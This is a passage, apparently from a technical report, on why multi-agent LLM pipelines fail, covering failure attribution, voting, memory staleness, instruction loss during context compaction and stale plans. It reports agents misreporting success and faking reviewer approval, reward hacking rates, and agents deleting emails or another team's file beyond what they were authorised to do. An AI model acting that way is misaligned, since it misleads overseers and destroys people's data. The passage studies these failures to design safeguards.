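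Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has an orchestrator with a fixed set of specialists, and SWE-Agent is a single programming agent with separate parts for planning and tool use. Who&When records only what each agent produced, while TraceElephant also records what each agent received, including its prompt, the visible history and the tool results. It also lets a method rerun the system from a chosen step. Experts labelled the deciding agent and step in each run. Before discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, so the step labels are somewhat uncertain.

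The best methods used a language model that could search the log like a programmer searching code. Its accuracy depended heavily on what the log contained:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and a description of the system | 66% | 30% |
| The same, with the option to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

In these tests the method was also given the correct final answer. Without that answer, step-level accuracy fell from 30 to 26 percent. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but they will not recover information that nobody recorded. An orchestrator that delegates through A2A, which hides the other agent's workings, is close to the case in the first row of the table.

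In Magentic-One, the method was also more accurate when the deciding step came later in the run. It found 8 percent of the early deciding steps, 19 percent of those in the middle and 52 percent of those near the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late failure often leaves direct evidence, such as conflicting information from two websites. A poor division of the task may cause no visible trouble until many steps later, when Magentic-One has already replanned several times. Accuracy did not follow this pattern in the other two systems.

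Orchestrators and planners caused between 18 and 29 percent of the failures, depending on the system. About half of the failures came from agents that worked with websites or edited code. These results differ greatly from Barrak's, partly because these agents work with pages and files that can be missing, malformed or unexpected, whereas a multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it.

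### Following an error through the log

A log lists steps in the order in which they happened, but an error travels along the dependencies between them. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reconstruct these dependencies with a method called EMFA. Suppose a user asks for the total price of a flight and a hotel:

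1. The orchestrator assigns the two searches.
2. The flight agent returns the price of the wrong flight.
3. The hotel agent returns a price for the wrong dates.
4. The hotel agent notices its mistake and corrects it.
5. A calculating agent adds the two prices.
6. The orchestrator reports the total.

EMFA begins with the step where the failure becomes visible, here step 6. A language model then turns the log into a graph, with an arrow from the step that produced a piece of information to each step that used it. EMFA works backward from step 6 to collect every step that contributed to the total. It then goes forward through these steps, and the model marks which ones introduce an error, pass it on, change it or correct it. Steps 2 and 3 each introduce an error, but step 4 corrects the one from step 3. Step 5 adds correctly and only passes on the wrong flight price.

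Some failures don't follow such a path because the agents keep repeating the same unsuccessful action. EMFA looks for these loops separately and selects the step that started or sustained each one. Each search contributes at most two candidate steps. For each candidate, the model predicts whether a minimal correction would have rescued the run. It predicts that correcting the flight price at step 2 would have done so, and EMFA therefore attributes the failure to the flight agent. These predictions are untested, since nobody reruns the pipeline with the corrected step.

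Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce DuoTrace in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They train a small neural network on successful runs to reconstruct the features of each step, such as its text, the agent and the tool. DuoTrace treats a step as unusual when the network reconstructs it poorly. It keeps the most unusual 20 percent of steps, together with the steps that directly called them or that they called, and passes this shorter log to an existing failure attribution method.

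Both groups tested on Who&When, which has 58 mostly long runs from Magentic-One and 126 shorter ones from Captain-Agent. The table shows how often each method found the right step. CHIEF is the strongest earlier method in the comparison by Liao and colleagues, and CORRECT did best with DuoTrace's filter.

| Method | Magentic-One | Captain-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4% | 19% |
| CHIEF | 29% | 46% |
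| EMFA | 33% | 50% |
| CORRECT | 21% | 52% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 31% | 59% |

EMFA beats CHIEF by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One runs and by 4.40 on the others. There are only 58 Magentic-One runs, so the gain there is two more correct answers. Liao and colleagues call their results state of the art without comparing them to CORRECT, which does slightly better on the Captain-Agent runs even without the filter. EMFA used GPT-4o and CORRECT used Qwen3.5-plus, so the table doesn't show which method is better.

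The evidence that the dependency graph helps is stronger. When Liao and colleagues let the model pick candidates without tracing how errors spread, EMFA's accuracy fell to 19 percent on the Magentic-One runs and 29 percent on the others. DuoTrace's filter improved all six methods that Zhang and colleagues combined it with, by an average of 7.7 points for steps and 11.2 for agents. It also reduced the text that one of the methods had to process by about 73 percent.

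The DuoTrace filter ranked the deciding step among the top 20 percent of steps in 91 percent of the Magentic-One runs, but CORRECT then picked it in only 31 percent. This suggests that narrowing down the suspicious steps is much easier than telling a cause from its consequences. Zhang and colleagues warn that an unusual step may not have caused the failure, and that a harmful step may look normal. On failures from a different collection, RealWorld, even the best combination found the right step only 23 percent of the time.

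An attribution method with this accuracy can save a developer time by pointing to a step to check first, but it is much too unreliable for a pipeline that automatically undoes the blamed step and continues from there.

### Asking several models the same question

Instead of looking for an error afterwards, a pipeline can try to outvote it. Suppose three models carry out the same step separately, each is right with probability 0.95, and the code accepts the majority answer. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

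0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

If each attempt at a step has an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, a ten-step pipeline has about a 60 percent chance of getting every step right. Taking a majority vote over three attempts at each step raises this to about 93 percent, but triples the number of attempts.

The improvement from voting depends on the models making different mistakes. If they share a mistake, they all vote for the same wrong answer and the code accepts it. If the three models always fail on the same inputs, voting leaves the chance of a correct result at 95 percent for each step and 60 percent for all ten.

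In a more realistic, intermediate case, all the models make the same mistake on 2 percent of inputs, perhaps because the instruction is ambiguous or they all received the same stale record, and their other 3 percentage points of error are independent. Three votes then raise accuracy to about 97.7 percent per step and 79 percent over ten steps. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the shared mistakes limit accuracy to 98 percent per step and 82 percent over ten steps. The voting formula is too optimistic when voters' errors are correlated, though correlation between the steps of one run can also make the p^n estimate too pessimistic.

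Voters also need to work separately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, a 2026 theoretical analysis, excludes general debate between language models from its formal model because the agents' messages can be persuasive and are "sometimes confidently wrong". One mistaken agent can then lead others to make the same error, so their errors are no longer independent.

### A million steps without an error

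*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates voting with a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The experiment used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A single model with an error rate of one in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

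MAKER gives each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The code keeps asking for answers to the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

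1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The probability of a perfect run is the probability that voting picks the correct answer at one step, raised to the number of steps. If each vote is correct with probability 0.999, a million-step run would be perfect about 35 percent of the time with a required lead of two votes, and 99.9 percent of the time with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

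These formulas assume independent errors, but MAKER's errors were not fully independent. If they were, a rate of one error per thousand votes would make the first two votes both wrong on about one step in a million. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted long answers and let code repair badly formatted ones. The error rate rose to around 10 percent for answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). MAKER therefore discards answers that exceed 750 tokens or break the required format and has the model answer again, which reduced the number of shared errors. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

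Several features made the puzzle suitable:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to plan.
- The position of the disks is small and contains everything the next step needs. Nothing outside the program can change it.
- Every step has one right answer in a fixed format, so code can count votes by exact comparison.
- The right answers were known in advance, which let the researchers measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose k before paying for the full run.
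- The steps are so alike that one error rate describes nearly all of them.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan without error. Few delegated steps follow a known plan, have a single right answer and involve only a few decisions. Two sub-agents asked to summarise the same contract will write different summaries, which may both be good, and another model would have to decide whether they agree. Larger steps are a problem even when there is a single right answer, because two votes match only if every decision inside the step matches. The team calculates that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of decisions per step.

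Voting also does not correct a wrong plan. If the strategy in MAKER's prompt had been wrong, the models might have agreed on a million wrong moves. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to divide the task. It has shown promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task whose answers code can check.

### False reports of success

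The orchestrator can respond to a sub-agent's error only if it detects the error. When a sub-agent reports that it could not finish, the orchestrator can try again, ask another model or tell the user. A false report of success prevents this, and every step that depends on the result goes ahead.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent. In one session, an agent was asked to convert a set of tests to a new format. It failed to convert one and deleted it. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary marked the conversion as complete. An orchestrator that received only the summary would have no reason to doubt it. Other agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, which undermines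 the checks that a pipeline with a critic relies on.

If each of ten delegated steps independently had a 2 percent chance of a severe false report, about 18 percent of runs would contain at least one. This is only illustrative because a whole coding session is usually longer than a delegated step, and the rate will vary with the model and the task.

Differences between models can be large. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure a related behaviour called reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. These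 rates do not directly measure false reports, because an agent can cheat and then admit it. They do suggest that the choice of sub-agent matters a great deal, and an orchestrator that picks the cheapest model for a subtask may be picking one that often cheats.

Asking the sub-agent whether it did the work is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Having another model inspect the work is better, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni's benchmark instead plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that code can detect when an agent takes one.

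A pipeline can apply the same principle by having code compare the reported result with the files. Counting the tests before and after the conversion would have revealed the deleted one. But code checks only what somebody thought to include. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a cache shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It would have passed a check that measured only free space.

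## Whether memory keeps up with changing facts

Errors can also enter a pipeline when a correct record goes out of date. State tracking is the ability to answer and act on the current value after a series of updates. It is harder than recall, which only requires finding what somebody once said.

Suppose the financial planner's memory store holds three notes from its user:

1. January: "My monthly investment budget is $1,000."
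2. March: "Make that $600 a month from now on."
3. June: "I've gone part-time, so let's halve what I put in."

The budget is now $300. In July, the planner searches the store for "the user's monthly investment budget". Many memory stores use similarity search. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and code returns the notes whose lists are closest to the query's. The January note almost repeats the query, so it will probably rank first, while the June note doesn't mention a budget at all. If the search returns only the January note, the planner invests $1,000. If it returns January and June, the planner halves the wrong figure and invests $500. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that outdated knowledge can remain highly relevant in meaning.

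Always using the newest note fails because the June note contains no amount, and a later note such as "put in $1,000 this December as a one-off" stops applying in January. Deleting old notes also fails because the June note makes sense only alongside the March one, and the user may ask what the budget was in February.

### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests cases where a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios, which a language model wrote and experts reviewed. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the change affects a related fact, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The two relevant conversations appear among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

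Each scenario has three queries, which makes 1,200 in total. For the cyclist, they are:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still commutes by bike
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day
- an everyday request that mentions neither the bike nor the injury, such as a commute plan for this week.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses. The first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for changes that spread to a related fact.

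| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 4 | 39 / 23 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the overall scores matter less than the differences between columns. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most of the changes, but it usually went along with a request that assumed the old fact was still true. This is worrying for delegation because an orchestrator's brief contains many such assumptions. A sub-agent that receives "the user cycles to work, so plan the bike's maintenance" may not have the conversation that contradicts it.

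Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday, and a good assistant would ask whether they had moved.

CUPMem, the team's prototype memory system, does most of its processing when it writes a record. Most memory systems add the new remark and leave the old one in place. CUPMem first extracts possible changes from a new conversation, then collects the stored facts they might affect. It includes facts in other categories, so news of a broken leg also brings up the cycling commute. A language model decides whether each old fact stays active, becomes stale, is replaced or becomes unknown. For later queries, the answering model treats only active facts as current, and CUPMem blocks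 premises that rest on stale ones.

This raised GPT-4o-mini from 9 to 68 percent, mostly through gains on direct questions and false premises. On everyday requests it still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without any memory system. A model decides which facts to retire, and a wrong decision affects every later query. STALE can't measure that risk well because each scenario is built around a fact that has changed, so a system that retired too many memories would lose few points.

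### Changes that the user states outright

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents StateMemBench, a benchmark whose conversations state every change and every dependency between facts, so systems don't have to guess them. It has 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance, with 322 graded questions. Code computes each correct answer by replaying the updates in order. The scenarios are designed to elicit a particular wrong answer, such as the old value, the value mentioned most often, or an outdated total. In some, the original value is still correct, which reveals systems that discard facts too readily.

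Given the whole conversation, GPT-5.4 Nano answered 28 percent correctly and DeepSeek V4 Flash 15 percent. Length can't be the main reason, since the 190 shorter conversations have only about 3,000 tokens each. But these are small, cheap models, and the researchers ran them with reasoning turned off.

The team's memory system, StateMem, works in three steps. Suppose the planner's user has also said that the yearly total will be $12,000, twelve times the monthly budget.

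1. After each message, a language model extracts facts as separate units and records which depend on which. Here it links the yearly total to the monthly budget. When the March message arrives, it marks the $1,000 budget as superseded and adds the $600 one.
2. Ordinary code follows the recorded links and flags the yearly total as needing a recheck. This takes no model call, and the time grows only in proportion to the number of links.
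3. When someone asks a question, the model sees all active facts with their flags and recalculates what it needs.

The code in step 2 doesn't calculate the new total of $7,200. A proof about the code could show that it flags the facts that depend on a superseded one, provided the model noticed the change and recorded the links. The proof wouldn't show that the model then recalculates correctly.

DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36 percent with StateMem, compared with 21 percent with the best alternative. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23 percent, about level with GraphRAG, a retrieval system that organises text as a graph. Most of the gain with DeepSeek came from marking facts as superseded, which raised the score from 17 to 30 percent. The deterministic pass, the one part of StateMem that a proof could easily cover, contributed little or nothing to accuracy. The score was slightly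 higher without it, at 37 percent, partly because the pass also flagged facts that were still correct.

Fan and colleagues got much better results from a single prompt. It gives the model the full transcript and has it list each relevant value and its revisions in order before answering, under rules such as "recalculate derived amounts". On 60 of the scenarios, the prompt raised the scores of six memory and retrieval systems using DeepSeek from 2 to 33 percent to 68 to 75 percent. A control prompt of similar length, without the ordered list or the rules, reached 43 to 57 percent. However, the rules target the mistakes that the benchmark provokes, and on an older memory benchmark they brought almost no improvement over the control prompt with DeepSeek. The method also needs a transcript that fits in the context, and a sub-agent often has no transcript.

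### Storing, finding and interpreting the current value

When a system gets a changed fact wrong, the answer alone doesn't show which step failed. *A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) separates three possibilities: the memory store may fail to keep the old and new values properly, the search may return the wrong one, or the answering model may misread the right record. The paper's benchmark, LTP, has 800 questions about ten user profiles, some on the present and some on the past.

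The paper's remedy, also called A-TMA, is an add-on for existing memory systems. It labels each record as current, superseded or part of a transition, and links it to the record it replaced. It then estimates from a question's wording whether it concerns the present or the past, selects matching records, and gives them to the answering model with their labels.

| Memory system | Old and new values both stored | Right evidence retrieved | Right answer |
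|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 1% | 30% | 19% |
| InsideOut | 100% | 24% | 12% |
| InsideOut with A-TMA | 100% | 85% | 66% |
| Graphiti/Zep | 100% | 71% | 52% |
| Graphiti/Zep with A-TMA | 100% | 81% | 64% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| A-Mem with A-TMA | 100% | 93% | 82% |

Mem0 almost never kept both values. InsideOut kept them but seldom found the right one. Graphiti/Zep found the right evidence much more often than it produced the right answer, so some of its failures must come from the last stage. That stage used a model with only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one would presumably misread fewer records.

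The benefit of the labels depends on the host system and the test. On LoCoMo, a general benchmark of long conversations, A-TMA made Graphiti/Zep's answers to questions about time closer in wording to the reference answers, but a judge model accepted only 32 percent of them, down from 37 percent.

The same separation explains the STALE results for LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old record but flagged only 3.3 percent of these records as needing an update. For direct questions and questions with false premises, its search then returned the new evidence in 77.5 percent of cases. Even with that evidence, the answering model failed on 99 percent of the questions with false premises, so better search would have helped very little.

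All these figures are rates on constructed cases, most of which contain a change chosen to cause trouble, so they cannot be used to bound the failure rate of a deployed pipeline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55 percent, for example, does not mean that it gets 45 percent of a real user's facts wrong. The benchmarks show that a system can store and retrieve the current value and still act on the old one, so a guarantee about memory has to cover interpretation as well as storage.

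### Instructions lost in a summary

Standing instructions can disappear altogether during compaction. When a long session approaches the limit of a model's context, the surrounding software has a language model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an agent called OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Yue wrote, in an account quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary. Compaction can't be the whole explanation, because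 the agent kept deleting after Yue sent messages such as "STOP OPENCLAW".

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. No agent deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

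Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on tasks where a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, comes early and a request that would break it comes later. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of episodes. To check the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 summaries without the rule, and it broke the rule 60 percent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summaries, violations fell to zero.

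Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7 percent of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction also weakened company rules, such as spending limits, far more than rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A pipeline's own spending limits and approval rules are therefore the most at risk.

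Chen kept the summaries very short, which makes losses more likely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic conditions. Agents had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. The first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The summary instructions had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

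Task scores showed little sign of this. For the two models with the largest contexts, scores hardly changed with the frequency of compaction. Some agents did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain the cheating.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its own files what it is building, but not which files the user wanted left untouched.

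Wang and colleagues report that compaction kept 17 percent of instructions. They mostly put a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material and used weaker models, so Salle and colleagues' figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Losing a fifth of instructions is still far too much when those instructions include safety rules.

### Instructions that never reach the sub-agent

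A sub-agent can miss an instruction even when nothing has been compacted, because it usually sees only what the orchestrator sends. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system whose sub-agents write computer-checked proofs without access to the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator can attach notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, but it has to choose the right notes.

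In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build AI agents, the orchestrator knew the name of a data field that the code needed but never passed it to the coding sub-agent in 29 of 292 builds (about 10 percent). The true rate is higher, because the benchmark blames the sub-agent when a detail reaches it after it has written the code. On compliance-review tasks, builds with this omission scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44, but weaker models omit more details and would score lower anyway.

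A hand-off between agents can also weaken an instruction. Suppose the planner may not invest until the compliance team approves. If the hand-off reads "compliance approval still pending", the transaction agent may treat this as background and go ahead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested hand-offs of this kind after confirming that the earlier agent had identified the obstacle. The obstacle stopped blocking the action in 76.7 percent of cases when the hand-off deferred responsibility for it, and in 97.2 percent when the message had passed through several rounds of compression. The researchers chose these hand-offs to study the effect, so the figures don't show how often ordinary hand-offs weaken a requirement.

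Permissions can also change as tasks are delegated. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "scope distortion" as a type of failure in which a later delegation omits, changes or broadens a limit it should have inherited. For example, "Buy approved funds for up to $1,000" might become "invest $1,000". The tool at the end of the chain may be unable to catch this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a sub-agent may call the tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user, so the tool can't check what the user allowed.

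### Keeping constraints outside the summary

One remedy is to store constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues have a small model copy any standing instruction from each user message into a list, which the software appends to the summary after every compaction. The list contained more than 90 percent of the instructions, and the share of test questions on which the model followed them rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Each question had two options, so 54 percent was close to guessing. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened.

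Chen instead keeps the exact wording of a rule and reinserts it at each compaction. This added about 47 tokens each time and removed all violations in the main tests. In the largest test, of 270 episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate was 0 to 1.4 percent. Agents also completed 99 percent of permitted actions, so the reminder didn't make them too cautious. The method works only for rules that someone can quote. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well where the operator controls that message, which many frameworks don't compact.

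Keeping a rule in view does not ensure that the model follows it. In the inbox experiment, deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was repeated right after compaction. A separate list of instructions can also become stale. If Yue had later told the agent to go ahead, "don't action until I tell you to" should have stopped applying, but Wang and colleagues describe only how to add instructions. Deciding when a constraint ends is the same state-tracking problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, found that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving information and pays less attention to governing or revoking it.

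Permissions don't need to pass through the model's text at all. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), infrastructure outside the models calculates what each agent may do. An agent gets only the permissions that both the delegating agent and its own role have:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here S(pᵢ) is the permitted scope of the i-th agent in the chain, and ⊓ denotes what two scopes have in common. The scope can only stay the same or shrink, however badly an orchestrator words its brief. If the user allows purchases of up to $1,000, a transaction agent whose role allows $5,000 is still limited to $1,000.

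A sub-agent may lack the information it needs to check some constraints. For example, a transaction agent that has only a description of the purchasing tool can't check whether a fund suits the user's risk profile. *SARC* (2026), a framework for passing constraints down a chain of agents, moves such a check back up to the deepest level that has the information. Every inherited check also takes time. A sub-agent three levels down might have twelve of them, and SARC requires it to refuse the call if it can't complete them within its time limit. A pipeline that follows this rule will therefore sometimes refuse a legitimate purchase.

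## Plans that rest on outdated inputs

An agent that has all its instructions intact and only current facts can still act on outdated information if it follows a plan that another agent made earlier. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) illustrates this with a shipping order. A planning agent reads requirement 3, which is to ship the order, and stores plan 3 in shared memory. A cancellation then creates requirement 4, but no agent replaces the plan. An executor agent later retrieves the latest plan and requirement, plan 3 and requirement 4, and ships the cancelled order.

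The executor sometimes detects the contradiction. Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows without any check, and in 28 of them the plan used the original requirement. In 10 of the 28, the executor had the revised requirement and acted correctly. In 15, it had the revised requirement but followed the outdated plan. In the other 3, its copy of the requirement was outdated too. The team chose this way of counting after seeing the results, so the figures show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

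### Three versions of one requirement

The PlanFence system compares three versions of each input. Each input has an owner, the only agent or system that may change it.

| Version | Symbol | In the shipping example |
|---|---|---|
| The one the plan used | F | Requirement 3 |
| The one the executor holds | C | Requirement 4 |
| The one the owner has now | H | Requirement 4 |

An ordinary freshness check compares C, the requirement in the executor's memory, with H, the latest requirement. Here both are requirement 4, so the check passes. But F, the requirement the plan was based on, is still requirement 3, and refreshing the executor's memory doesn't change it. To detect the outdated plan, a check has to compare F with H.

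Chen and colleagues call an action observation-current if the executor's version of every relevant input (C) matches the current version (H), and derivation-current if the version used to make the plan (F) matches H. An action can meet either condition without the other. For example, an executor may receive a plan based on version 4 of a requirement, which is current, while its own copy is still version 3. PlanFence releases an action only if all three versions match, so it would request a new plan here even though the old one used the current requirement.

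### From the plan back to its inputs

Whenever a model writes a plan or another derived record, PlanFence requires the application to store the exact identifiers of the records it gave the model. These parent links are a form of provenance, a record of where information came from. The developer must also declare which inputs matter for each protected action. Neither step relies on the model's own account of what it used.

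When the executor is about to ship the order, the code proceeds as follows:

1. It notes which version of each declared input the executor holds. This is C.
2. It follows the parent links back from the plan. On each branch it stops at the first declared input and notes the version. If it finds exactly one version of every declared input, these versions are F. If a record is missing or two versions of an input turn up, it blocks the action.
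3. It queries each owner for the current version, H, and blocks the action if a query fails.
4. If F, C and H agree, it releases the action.
5. Otherwise it fetches any newer records and requests a new plan. The model replans from the refreshed inputs, the application stores the new plan with its own links, and the check runs again. A second mismatch blocks the action.

The code follows links to find inputs that a plan used indirectly. If the planner read only a colleague's review of requirement 3, the plan links to the review and the review links to requirement 3, so the code still finds it. The code stops at the first declared input to avoid false alarms. Requirement 4 may link to requirement 3 as the version it replaced, and a plan based on requirement 4 shouldn't fail because of that link.

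### The guarantee and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues prove that later updates never change F. Stored records are immutable, so installing requirement 4 leaves plan 3 and its links as they were. They also prove that if F = H for every declared input, each input covered by the check matched the version its owner returned. The code follows every branch, so it must reach the version the plan used. It then compares that version with H, or blocks if it also finds another version.

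The proof assumes that:

- the parent links are accurate and complete, and the records they lead to are still available
- the declared inputs include everything that matters for the action, and the code can reach each one without passing through another declared input
- the owners are honest and their replies authentic.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet because the developer has to foresee which inputs matter. PlanFence doesn't check undeclared inputs. Declaring too many inputs usually just causes extra replanning and blocking, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose a plan uses version 4 of a requirement directly, along with a review of version 3. If the developer declares only the requirement, the code finds both versions and blocks the action. If the developer also declares the review, the code stops at the review and never reaches version 3, so the action goes ahead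 as long as the review is the latest one.

A plan based on current inputs can still be bad. In a control test where no input changed, 2 of 30 recorded decisions failed the task.

### What the tests found

The team used S-Bus, a service that checks whether the data behind an agent's action are still current, to find out why existing checks miss inherited plans. S-Bus detected all 30 changes to the requirement when one session both planned and acted, but none when a later agent inherited the plan, because that agent had read only the new requirement. When the researchers supplied the versions behind the plan, S-Bus again detected all 30. PlanFence recovered those versions from the links and detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

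Chen and colleagues then ran 30 live workflows, each with five agents using the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and changed the requirement once after planning. With a freshness check alone, the executor acted on the outdated plan every time. All 30 workflows finished correctly with PlanFence, and also with a central service that kept the same links.

The freshness check could not help in this comparison because the executor refreshed its memory only after choosing an action. In a later test, the executor refreshed first and chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. All 30 tasks still failed because an auditing agent later in the pipeline read the old requirement and took a wrong corrective action. PlanFence passes the checked inputs on to the auditor, so part of its advantage comes from this hand-off rather than from the check itself.

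Checking before each action takes time, but so does the alternative of sending every update to every agent. The team measured the median delay per action by replaying recorded decisions with delays from a real mobile network:

| Updates per action | PlanFence | Synchronising after each update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 143 ms | 52 ms |
| 1 | 237 ms | 187 ms |
| 4 | 231 ms | 403 ms |
| 16 | 227 ms | 1,196 ms |

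PlanFence is faster than synchronising when inputs change more often than agents act, and slower when inputs change less often. One model call in the live workflows took about 600 ms.

Frequent changes can also stop PlanFence from acting at all. When replanning took two seconds and the requirement changed about twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When only unrelated records changed at that rate, it completed all 30. It also blocked all nine live attempts in which the requirement changed while the model was replanning. Because the order never goes out when PlanFence keeps blocking, it guarantees safety but not liveness.

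### The gap between check and use

An input can still change after its owner replies and before the action takes effect. In the tests with continuing updates, PlanFence released 252 actions whose inputs all matched at the check, and this happened in one of them, about 9 ms after the owner's reply arrived. When there are several owners, they reply at different moments, so the versions they return may never all have been current at once.

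When an input changes between being checked and being used, programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe it as a vulnerability of language-model agents, which read something in one step and act in the next as if it hasn't changed. Running the model between the two steps makes the gap much longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a browser agent may take several seconds to choose an action after reading a page, and that it can't check the page and act on it in one indivisible step.

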